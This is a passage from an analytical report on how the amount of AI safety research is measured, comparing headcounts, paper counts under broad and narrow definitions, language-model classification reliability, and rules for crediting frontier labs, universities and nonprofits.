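Lab researchers also contribute to research outside the labs. Over a year, about ten members of Shah's group did substantial mentoring outside the company, supervising around 50 external researchers who produced about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar report that the group advised on more than 70 pieces of external work in the two years to July 2026. A headcount correctly places the ten mentors in the lab and the 50 researchers outside it. But if the ten stopped mentoring, research outside the lab would suffer while the lab share of the headcount stayed the same.

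AI systems are now a larger complication for headcounts, because they could let a lab produce more safety research without hiring anyone, or while its safety team shrank. In MATS Research's interviews in late 2025, some lab teams said that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that could build whole software features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

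The labs are also trying to automate safety research with AI systems. OpenAI included "Automating Alignment" among the projects it reported to the Future of Life Institute, and the Shallow Review lists automated alignment research as work for Google DeepMind's safety engineers. If these projects succeed, an organisation that can afford to run many agents could do more research with the same staff. FTE counts would not include the agents' work because they measure only the hours that people work.

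## How far the answer depends on what counts as safety research

The unclear boundary of safety research makes lab staff hard to count, and it affects paper counts even more. The number of safety papers has grown by about 30% a year under broad definitions and, since 2022, has more than doubled each year on average under a narrow one. All the published counts go up, but the rate of growth depends on the definition. So does whether a university group that studies faulty image recognition belongs to the same field as Anthropic's interpretability team.

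### Broad definitions

ETO counts research as safety research if it is about making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This covers most of what can go wrong with any AI system. Papers on keeping a driverless car's cameras accurate in heavy rain or removing racial bias from credit scores would count. The definition tends to leave out policy research, privacy-preserving machine learning and philosophical arguments about what fairness means.

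Using this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312%, or about 33% a year, and safety made up about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% and the same 2% share.

The two editions are weak evidence that the share held steady. Their six-year periods overlap by five years, and each 2% figure is a rounded average over the whole period. The share could have risen by half between 2018 and 2023 without changing either figure.

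To turn its staff's labels into a classifier, ETO wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept those with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule marked as being about safety really were. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained the classifier on those labels. The classifier's precision may be higher or lower than 74%, because that figure is a minimum for each rule and the classifier draws on many rules. One clue was the year of publication, so if the classifier learned to treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, some of the measured growth comes from the method.

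ETO warns that the classifier produces false positives, which matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI articles are about safety, and a classifier finds all 20 but also mislabels 1% of the other 980 as safety. It flags about 30 articles, a third of them wrongly. Such mistakes also make growth look smaller in percentage terms. If the true number had been 10 in every 1,000 a few years earlier, the classifier would have flagged about 20, so a doubling would look like a 50% increase.

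Figures from a later update, which covers 2019 to 2024, imply that safety made up just under 3% of AI research articles. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles overall.

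ETO changed its data between editions, so the share probably didn't jump from 2% to 3% in a year. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, it dropped the articles from Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, and changed how it sorts articles into fields. The American figures suggest how much such changes matter. In the previous edition, 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. The new period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output was growing, so the number should have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

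With a definition this broad, the frontier labs account for a very small share of the articles. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The tenth company has 76 articles, so each lab has at most 76 of the roughly 56,000. Growth was also much slower in the United States (66% from 2019 to 2024) than in China (365%) or India (1,481%).

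Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. A keyword search of papers from six conferences found 696 in 2022 and 1,521 in 2025, growth of 30% a year. Papers in the "security and safety" subtopic rose from 285 to 641 over the same period, with a small dip in 2023. At the four general AI conferences among the six, responsible AI has made up around 8% of accepted papers since 2019, except at one conference in 2024, where the share was higher.

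Keyword searches are easy to run and repeat, but they can pick up a lot of unrelated work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a list of 114 safety keywords on papers they had sorted by hand. The list caught 91% of the safety papers but also let through 41% of the unrelated ones, so they added a language model to remove the mistakes. Searches also go out of date as researchers change the words they use, which is why ETO's *New features* calls them "brittle".

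### A narrow definition

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with racism against Black people, so they took their definition from frontier AI companies' published safety frameworks, which determine the risks those companies act on. They defined safety research as "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. They classed work on less capable systems separately as reliability, and work on harms such as discrimination as ethics.

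| Kind of work | ETO | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an image classifier accurate in bad conditions | Safety | Reliability |
| Defending an image classifier against deliberate attack | Safety | Reliability |
| Defending a chatbot against deliberate attack | Safety | Safety |
| Finding out how a language model represents facts | Safety | Safety |
| Reducing racial bias in a hiring tool | Safety | Ethics |
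| Training a model without exposing private data | Usually not safety | Ethics |

Silva and Oduro applied these rules in two stages to 69,290 papers from ten conferences. First, a DeepSeek language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one class. Its instructions were to keep doubtful papers, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. It classed 3,172 papers as safety research. Then a second DeepSeek model, with much longer instructions, judged how central safety was to each of these papers and dropped those that mentioned it only in passing, which left 2,182.

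| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

To check the labels, both stages were rerun on samples with Google's Gemma model. Gemma agreed with the original model on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper, and on 85% of second-stage decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough. Chance inflates the 85%, because most papers pass the second stage and even two careless judges would often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the second.

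One of the two researchers then reviewed all 131 disagreements about labels and sided with the DeepSeek models in 96, including 29 of the 34 about the second stage. This result is reassuring about the second stage, but it rests on one person's reading of titles and abstracts. The review also couldn't catch papers that both models mislabeled in the same way.

The definition matters more than these errors. Both teams used language models to read papers from many of the same conferences, but Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva and Oduro's first stage classed only 27% of these as safety, with 32% in general machine learning, 31% in reliability and 10% in ethics.

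### Growth rates under each definition

A third kind of count covers preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, searched the preprint site arXiv for safety keywords and counted each paper once. It found 427 papers from 2022 and 3,813 from 2025.

| Count | Period | First year | Last year | Growth a year |
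|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, broad safety | 2018 to 2023 | not given | not given | 33% |
| Stanford HAI, responsible AI | 2022 to 2025 | 696 | 1,521 | 30% |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety | 2022 to 2025 | 285 | 641 | 31% |
| *A genealogy of AI safety*, preprints | 2022 to 2025 | 427 | 3,813 | 107% |
| *Whose Safety?*, narrow safety | 2022 to 2025 | 63 to 92 | 1,282 | 140% to 170% |

(The range of 63 to 92 assumes that the number of papers didn't fall between 2020 and 2022.)

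The definition can't explain all of these differences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrow definition much like Silva and Oduro's and counts 48 papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025 at three of Stanford HAI's six conferences. Its count was about a sixth of Stanford HAI's "security and safety" count in 2022 but larger in 2025, despite covering fewer conferences. The most likely reason is that Stanford HAI's keywords missed many of the newer papers. If so, Stanford HAI's 31% is too low, and the flat 8% share for responsible AI may be partly due to outdated keywords.

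The broad growth rates happen to match the 30% a year between McAleese's two headcounts, but they measure a different and much larger group of people. The narrow count is closer to McAleese's subject, but its papers grew 14- to 20-fold from 2022 to 2025, while his technical FTEs grew 2.2-fold. If the people on his lists had written all the papers, their output per person would have had to rise six- to ninefold in three years. AI tools may have helped, but it is much more likely that most of the new papers come from people he didn't count. This supports the objection from CHAI that his method misses university groups that do safety work without calling it that.

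### Agent foundations and misleading shares

A topic's share of safety papers can fall sharply even when the number of papers on it doesn't. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI used to specialise in, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number on agent foundations went from about 6 to about 8. The conferences accepted 37 such papers over all six years, an average of roughly six a year.

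Agent foundations did shrink as a share of accepted papers, from about 0.09% in 2020 to 0.04% in 2025, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025. With only six or eight agent foundations papers, though, a single productive research group could reverse that decline. The conference figures also leave out workshops, journals and online posts, so they are weak evidence of what happened to the field when MIRI let its team go.

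Interpretability is a more extreme case. Counted together with a small amount of related work on monitoring models, it fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, even as the number of papers rose from 19 to about 417. The percentages alone could give the false impression that researchers were giving up on interpretability.

Few papers at these conferences deal directly with the catastrophes that worry many safety researchers. Only 28 of the 2,182 are on scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk or keeping a hostile AI system under control. Counting only these as safety research would leave almost none in any year. Much of this work probably appears in company reports and blog posts, so applying a stricter definition would require a collection that includes them.

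### How much of the growth is new effort

The number of safety papers rose mostly because they made up a larger share of accepted papers, and less because conferences grew. The ten conferences accepted 2.4 times as many papers in 2025 as in an average year in 2021 and 2022. If safety papers' share hadn't changed, their number would have risen from 63 a year to about 150. It rose to 1,282 because their share also grew 8.5-fold.

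The growth of language model research explains much more of the increase. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, an attack on a chatbot counts as safety research, but an attack on an image classifier counts as reliability research. A doctoral student who spent 2021 fooling image classifiers and 2025 fooling chatbots would enter the count without really changing field. Safety papers on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from about 6 in 2020 to about 770 in 2025, accounting for around 60% of the whole increase in safety papers. Not all of the researchers who wrote them came from older work on robustness, but the data are consistent with many having done so. According to ETO, the number of articles on large language models grew almost tenfold between 2019 and 2024, so there would be many more papers on their safety even if the share of articles about safety had stayed the same.

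Whether such a transfer counts as growth depends on the question. A funder counting the people who can find weaknesses in frontier models should include the student, whose skill now applies to those models. But the transfer doesn't increase society's total effort to make AI safe, because the student was already making AI systems more reliable.

Relabelling in the strict sense means describing the same work in new words. A classifier that applies one definition to every year, as Silva and Oduro's does, protects against some of this, because adding the word "safety" to a title isn't enough for a paper to be counted. It still uses only abstracts, though, where authors explain why their work matters. In 2020 a researcher might have presented a method for correcting a badly specified goal as a way to get better results, but in 2025 the same researcher had good reasons to mention the risks of advanced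 AI.

The two stages of Silva and Oduro's method hint at how large this effect could be. Silva and Oduro argue that the second stage didn't create the trend, because the first-stage share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. But that difference is much larger relative to the final share in 2020, which was 0.5%, than in 2025, when it was 6.4%. The first-stage share would have been about 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and about 8% to 8.5% in 2025, so it would have grown by a factor of 3.4 to 4, while the final share grew 13-fold.

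On these figures, only a fifth to a quarter of the papers that passed the first stage in 2020 also passed the second, compared with about four fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro take this to mean that safety research became more committed as it grew. It could also mean that authors learned to put safety at the centre of their abstracts. The second-stage label, with a kappa of 0.46, is the least reliable in the study, and the 13-fold rise depends on it. A fourfold rise in share would still be large, and because the conferences are almost three times as big, it would mean 10 to 12 times as many papers.

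Ethics researchers don't seem to have supplied much of the growth. If many of them had begun to call their work safety, the ethics share of accepted papers should have fallen, but it stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This is weaker evidence, because the figure pools papers from 2020 to 2025 and so can't show whether anyone moved between the two fields, and because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

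Work can also lose the safety label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in which people rate a model's answers, began partly as safety research and is now a standard step in building commercial models. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 43 preprints on this and closely related methods in 2022 and 1,777 in 2025. Silva and Oduro's safety class has only 398 papers on alignment training of any kind over six years. The two collections differ, but most papers on human feedback are evidently no longer presented as safety research. Counting them all would make the field look much bigger. It would probably also raise the labs' share, since every company that trains a chatbot uses such methods.

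### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The simplest test is to add the reliability papers back into each year's count. If researchers mainly moved from image classifiers to chatbots, reliability should have shrunk as a share of accepted papers while safety grew, and their combined share should have risen much less than 13-fold. Silva and Oduro plan to release the data needed for this test.

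A researcher could learn more by taking everyone who wrote a safety paper in 2025 and looking up what they published in 2021 and 2022. Those who had published on robustness would be transfers from that area, those who had published on other machine learning would be recruits from the wider field, and those with no papers would mostly be new to research. ETO's *Documentation* describes labels that make this possible on a large scale by marking the AI safety articles in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The labels use ETO's broad definition, so the researcher would need to combine them with a narrower one.

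Roytburg and Miller's data suggest that many of these authors would work on safety only briefly. Of the 20,690 people who wrote the safety and ethics papers in their collection, 78% wrote only one. Some were new in 2025 and may write more, and some published work outside the collection. But part of the rise in papers may come from students who write one, on jailbreaks for example, and then take jobs outside safety research.

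Testing for relabelling in the strict sense would require a blind comparison. Judges could read the methods and results of papers from 2020 and 2025, with the dates, introductions and stated motives removed, and decide which would help make a very capable model safer. If they chose nearly the same share of papers from 2020 as from 2025, much of the rise in the narrow count would come from changes in how researchers describe their work. Language models could now do most of the reading cheaply, but people would have to check a sample, because a model can often guess a paper's date from the AI systems tested in it.

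## Whose papers they are: labs, universities and nonprofits

Suppose a safety paper has four authors. The first is a doctoral student, the second is a fellow student at the same university, the third works at a nonprofit, and the fourth, who supervised the project, works at a frontier lab. The lab's share of the paper depends on the rule for giving credit.

| Rule | Lab | University | Nonprofit |
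|---|---|---|---|
| Any author | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First author | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An any-author count credits every organisation with at least one author, so this paper is counted three times. A lead count credits only the organisation that the person counting thinks led the work. A first-author count credits the first author's organisation, because by convention in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. Both methods credit this paper to the university, but in a lead count, someone who thought the supervisor had led the project would credit it to the lab. A fractional count splits the paper equally among its four authors, as if they had all done the same amount of work.

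The choice of rule can reverse a trend. In a hypothetical year with 100 safety papers, lab staff write 10 on their own, 30 are joint papers with the same mix of authors as the paper above, and 60 have no lab author. A few years later, joint papers have doubled to 60 and the other counts are unchanged.

| Rule (invented figures) | Lab share before | Lab share after |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | 40% | 54% |
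| Fractional | 18% | 19% |
| Lead or first author | 10% | 8% |

The labs now contribute to more than half of the field's papers under the any-author rule, but their share has shrunk under the lead rule. Researchers who join a lab and keep supervising students at their old university would produce this pattern, so a count meant to test whether safety research moved into the labs should ideally report both figures.

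### Safety papers at three conferences

The most useful count here covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A DeepSeek language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
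| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers more than doubled every year from 2022 to 2025, and Silva and Oduro found similar growth across a larger set of conferences. The early counts are too small to conclude much from. In 2020, the conference papers nearly tripled, from 9 to 26, while the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older list of research on the safety of transformative AI, recorded a drop in technical work.

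To find out who produced the safety papers, the compilers searched the full text of about 2,300 of them for the names of known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model then classified each name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that seemed to have led each paper.

| Organisation | Papers by any author | Papers by lead |
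|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 107 | 42 |
| OpenAI | 74 | no more than 42 |
| Anthropic | 51 | no more than 42 |
| All three labs, as a share of safety papers | 5% to 10% | 2% to 6% |

(The compilers' summary gives lead totals only for the top three organisations, which don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The shares are ranges partly for that reason and partly because some papers have authors from two labs.)

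Even by the more generous rule, about nine in ten safety papers at these conferences had no author from the three main labs. The labs' share of papers is lower than their 15% share of FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list, as one would expect if many of the papers come from university groups that his list leaves out.

Researchers outside DeepMind led 65 of the 107 papers with a DeepMind author. The compilers take this as a sign that lab researchers often mentor outsiders and write papers with them. Shah and Farquhar likewise reported that members of DeepMind's safety group supervise dozens of external researchers.

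Two organisations outside the labs led the most papers, the MATS fellowship with 48 and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46. Their narrow lead over DeepMind, with 42, comes partly from how the compilers assigned credit. A company was counted as leading a paper only if its own people led it, whereas a fellowship could be counted because it was thanked in the acknowledgements. The compilers admit they were lax with non-corporate organisations. They credited Mila with some papers that its researchers only co-wrote or mentored, and they say DeepMind and Anthropic would gain a good deal from the same treatment.

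The compilers also warn that their data are incomplete. They searched only for organisations on their own list, and only on the first page and in the first part of the acknowledgements, and they estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the labs' maximum share of papers, counting any paper with at least one lab author, from 10% to 11%. They found no full text for 45 of the 2026 papers because the titles had changed. A larger gap is that the conferences leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. The compilers therefore describe their data as a record of how safety research is entering mainstream machine learning, and warn against reading it as a survey of the whole field.

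### Whether the labs' share of conference papers rose

Although the totals for each lab combine all years, they limit how far the labs' share can have risen. Only 215 of the safety papers date from before 2024. Even if every paper with a lab author had appeared since then, lab authors would be on only about 11% of the papers from 2024 onward, or 12% after allowing for missed affiliations.

The labs' share may have risen by a smaller amount after 2023. It rose if they had fewer than about 22 of the 215 earlier papers, and fell if they had more. The compilers have released their data, so counting the lab papers by year would show whether the share rose or fell.

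There is some indirect evidence of a fall. About 600 safety papers had a connection to an organisation or funder on the compilers' list, including 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026, or 16%. That leaves roughly 450 of the 1,330 papers from 2019 to 2025, or about a third, so the share in 2026 was about half that of the earlier years. The share in 2019 alone was 56%, but that is 5 of only 9 papers, which is too few to conclude much from.

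Labs account for up to 232 of the 600 connected papers. If they had made up the same part of the connected papers throughout, their share of all safety papers would have been about 13% up to 2025 and 6% in 2026. This is a rough guide, because the labs could have grown within the connected group while the others shrank. The group also includes any university paper with a listed funder in its acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, more than ten times as many as the next charitable funder.

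The compilers conclude that dedicated safety organisations publish more every year but that most of the growth comes from people outside them. The typical safety paper at these conferences now comes from a newcomer at an ordinary computer science department who has no grant from a safety funder and no lab co-author. Debates about whether researchers left nonprofits for labs mostly concern a group that writes a small and shrinking share of the conference papers.

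### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports a much higher lab share, with companies producing 37% of safety and reliability papers from 2020 to early 2025, but it counts only five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). It doesn't count Oxford, Mila, any Chinese university, any nonprofit or any government institute.

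The 37% is the companies' share of papers from just five companies and six universities. If the outside organisations missing from the count published as much in total as the six universities, the share would fall to 23%, and if they published three times as much, it would fall to 13%. The five companies are also a wider group than the frontier labs. Microsoft wrote about a quarter of the group's generative AI papers, and the Google DeepMind row includes the rest of Google.

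The sample also covers different kinds of work from McAleese's, including research on bias, privacy and policy, and on whether products work reliably. The researchers searched for papers on language models and other generative AI, used keywords to pick out those that might be about safety, and then used an OpenAI model to remove false matches. This left 1,178 papers, 795 academic and 383 corporate. Excluding the fractions of papers credited to co-authors elsewhere leaves 438 academic and 255 corporate papers.

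The fractional rule helps the companies in this sample, raising their share from 33% to 37%, because they received credit for about two thirds of each of their papers on average, while the universities received 55%. The rule hurt the lab in the invented example because it had supplied only one author in four. The effect depends on whether a lab mostly writes its own papers or mostly joins other people's.

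Authors with several affiliations are another problem for fractional counts. The researchers gave each author a single employer, choosing one of the study's eleven institutions if the author listed any, so someone with posts at Oxford and DeepMind counts entirely as DeepMind. This probably affects few papers, but those papers are likely to involve the senior people whose moves are most disputed.

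Safety research makes up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. Google DeepMind also published more safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities, even by the fractional rule. Using its own broad definition of safety, ETO found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles in the world. A company can be the largest single producer and still account for a small share of the total, because hundreds of universities each publish a little.

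The companies clearly dominate in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the universities. In generative AI research in general, the five companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities, and OpenAI's averaged 278.

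These averages depend on a few famous papers. The data omit the about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback. Including them would raise OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research from 17,709 to nearly 31,000. Citations are also a poor measure of safety research. For example, many of the people who cite that paper are building chatbots, and they cite it because the method makes models more useful.

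*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* doesn't give the labs' share of safety papers by year, but its charts show the companies' papers on alignment and on testing models increasing quickly while their interest in bias faded. Papers on generative AI as a whole seem to have generally declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

Some of that decline probably comes from the publication database, which may have been slow to add recent papers or match them to institutions. By these figures, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also published noticeably fewer papers in 2024. It would be strange for so many leading institutions to publish less in a year when the three big conferences accepted 35% more papers than the year before. DeepMind's larger drop is more likely to be real, and there are independent reports that could explain it.

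### The labs' own papers, 2022 to 2024

Delaney and colleagues made the most careful early list of the labs' own papers. They credited a paper to Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI if its first author worked there or if the company published it on its own website. Under that rule, the hypothetical paper at the start of this section counts as the university's, unless the lab publishes it on its site, in which case it counts entirely as the lab's.

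The list has 80 papers from the three labs, or about 31 a year. It leaves out everyone else's papers, so it can't give a lab share by itself. A keyword search found 427 safety preprints for 2022. If the labs published at an even rate, they wrote very roughly 7% of that number. This is close to the three labs' 2% to 6% share at the conferences under the lead rule. The collections are too different to treat the small gap as a decline, but both indicate that the labs lead only a small part of published safety research.

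Counts like this can easily miss papers. The first version of the list had only 61 because errors in the code excluded relevant preprints. The corrected version had 80. A reader who knew DeepMind's interpretability research then reported that the dataset still missed about half of it. Delaney and colleagues explained that most of the missing papers had no matching keyword in the title and no link from the company's website. They chose not to add these papers, because correcting only DeepMind's record by hand would have made the comparison with other companies unfair.

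Interpretability accounted for 19 of the 80 papers. If the list omits ten DeepMind interpretability papers, for example, adding them would increase that category by about half and the whole list by an eighth.

The companies also differ in what they call a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", short reports on interpretability work in progress, because Anthropic's website labelled them as papers. They did not count comparable notes that DeepMind researchers published as blog posts. DeepMind also absorbed Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues left Google Brain out before that date and included its former staff afterwards, so DeepMind's output could appear to jump in 2023 even if the two groups together published no more than before.

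One reader took the list mainly as evidence that most safety research happens outside the top labs. The labs had two papers on unlearning (methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge), and the reader wouldn't be surprised if outsiders had published more than 90 on that topic alone. Another reader replied that counting papers wasn't a good way to compare the two groups, but still thought outside research was competitive with the labs' and had probably contributed more to safety in total.

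*List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* starts from Delaney and colleagues' list, concentrates on the most serious risks, and includes work that never became a formal paper. Its compiler planned to have safety researchers score every item, so that the labs could be compared on quality as well as quantity. The compiler dropped this plan, mainly because it would be hard to find people willing to do the scoring.

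The list also leaves out most joint work with outsiders, including MATS, an omission its compiler calls "pretty bad". This could matter a lot for DeepMind, because outsiders led three fifths of the conference papers with a DeepMind author. The compiler adds that most of the credit for a paper should go to its researchers in any case. A lab helps by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, and does harm when it makes them publish less.

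### Work that never becomes a countable paper

Counts made from publication databases can miss a whole lab. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* took most of its data from OpenAlex, a free index that contained no papers from Anthropic. The researchers had to collect Anthropic's papers from its website, along with some of OpenAI's. A count from OpenAlex alone would have shown no papers from the lab with the most safety researchers on McAleese's list. The same gap may help explain why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data.

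Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its work as long interactive web pages on its own site. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to pick out those on safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers, but it missed two from the interpretability site. A former member of the team pointed out that the preprint copies of its papers have almost no citations. Presumably people cite the web pages instead, so a search that follows citations between preprints is likely to miss some of the lab's best-known research.

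Publishing on company sites is common in the industry. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues of all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point up to 2025. They found 2,077 papers with a company employee as first or corresponding author, and more than half the companies had none. OpenAI has around 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had five or more such papers. OpenAI's papers still received almost 40% of all citations to the 2,077 papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said many firms now prefer blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not track.

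Paper counts miss research outside the labs in the same way. Independent researchers and nonprofit staff often publish on the forum LessWrong. When a reader asked whether the Claude database included LessWrong posts, its compiler replied that the original search had found only a couple, which was clearly too few. University researchers are the least affected because they depend on publishing papers. Paper counts therefore understate the work of both labs and nonprofits relative to universities, and it isn't obvious which they understate more.

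Secrecy, unlike blogging, mainly affects the labs. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI firms had begun asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, although many had left universities partly because they were promised they could keep publishing. The most specific reports are about Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the lab had imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies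 to protect its teams' ability to contribute to research.

Some of the withheld work was close to safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the lab held back results that made Google's models look weak, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A study showing that a model is easy to trick into giving dangerous instructions could fall into either group. Delaney and colleagues expected secrecy to vary by topic. They thought interpretability results were fairly harmless to publish, but that research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get round a company's defences. If so, interpretability makes up a larger share of the labs' published papers than of their actual work.

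An embargo lowers a lab's paper count only temporarily. If DeepMind delayed a fifth of its papers by six months, its total would fall by about a tenth in the first year and then return to normal. Papers that the lab never releases are missing from every year's count. A lasting fall in DeepMind's output would therefore suggest that it was withholding results permanently, or that its researchers had stopped writing papers to work on products.

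DeepMind's staff appears to have grown while its output of generative AI papers fell sharply, so the paper count is a misleading guide to headcount. Nolan reports an estimate by the data company Zeki that the number of researchers and advanced engineers at DeepMind has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. By Rohin Shah's figures, the lab's main safety teams grew even faster, nearly doubling between the end of 2022 and August 2024.

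Labs can also affect what outsiders publish. In October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over the publications of independent organisations that test their models. If evaluators accept such terms, some of their work will go unpublished, and paper counts will understate research outside the labs as well.

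### Industry's share of AI preprints

Many people expect the labs to have taken over safety research because companies had already become much more important in AI research overall. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, review several studies that found a growing corporate presence at the main conferences during the 2010s. They also found that universities still wrote the vast majority of AI papers, but that papers with a company author received more citations and more attention online. A paper in *Science*, summarised by Eastwood for MIT's Sloan School of Management, attributed industry's growing lead to its computing power and data, which also help it hire researchers.

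That shift mostly happened before the period in dispute. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. The researchers looked up author affiliations and used a language model to classify each paper as academic, industry or mixed. The model classified 93 of 100 test papers correctly. About a third of the collection had no usable affiliation, so the researchers checked 50 of these papers by hand for each year and divided the rest of that year's in the same proportions. The shares below come from their yearly totals.

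| Year | Any industry author, known affiliations only | Any industry author, adjusted | Industry authors only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38% | 36% | 9% |
| 2022 | 39% | 35% | 9% |
| 2023 | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 2024 | 36% | 35% | 10% |
| 2025 | 35% | 36% | 9% |

The number of preprints more than tripled in these years, but industry's share hardly changed. The dip in 2023 may not be real, because a hand-checked sample of 50 can easily be off by ten percentage points, which would move that year's adjusted figure by about three points. Industry here includes every kind of company, so the frontier labs could have gained or lost ground within it. Still, there was no general movement of published AI research into companies after ChatGPT that would have taken safety research with it.

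Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether academic and industry researchers had begun to write together more often. They compared the number of mixed papers with the number that would arise if authors teamed up at random. If a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, the chance that a paper with *k* authors is mixed is

P = 1 − *a*^*k* − (1 − *a*)^*k*

For example, if 80% of authors are academics and a paper has five authors, P is about 67%. The actual number of mixed papers was usually between a quarter and a third of what this formula predicts, or up to about half after adjusting for unknown affiliations. This ratio showed no lasting rise over the five years, which is more interesting than its low level, since people mostly write papers with their own colleagues.

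The choice of credit rule greatly affects industry's share of these preprints but barely changes the trend, because mixed papers made up about 27% of the total in both 2021 and 2025. In 2025, industry's share was 9% if only papers written entirely by companies count, about 23% if half of each mixed paper counts as well, and 36% if every paper with any industry author counts. In 2021, the three figures were 9%, 22% and 36%.
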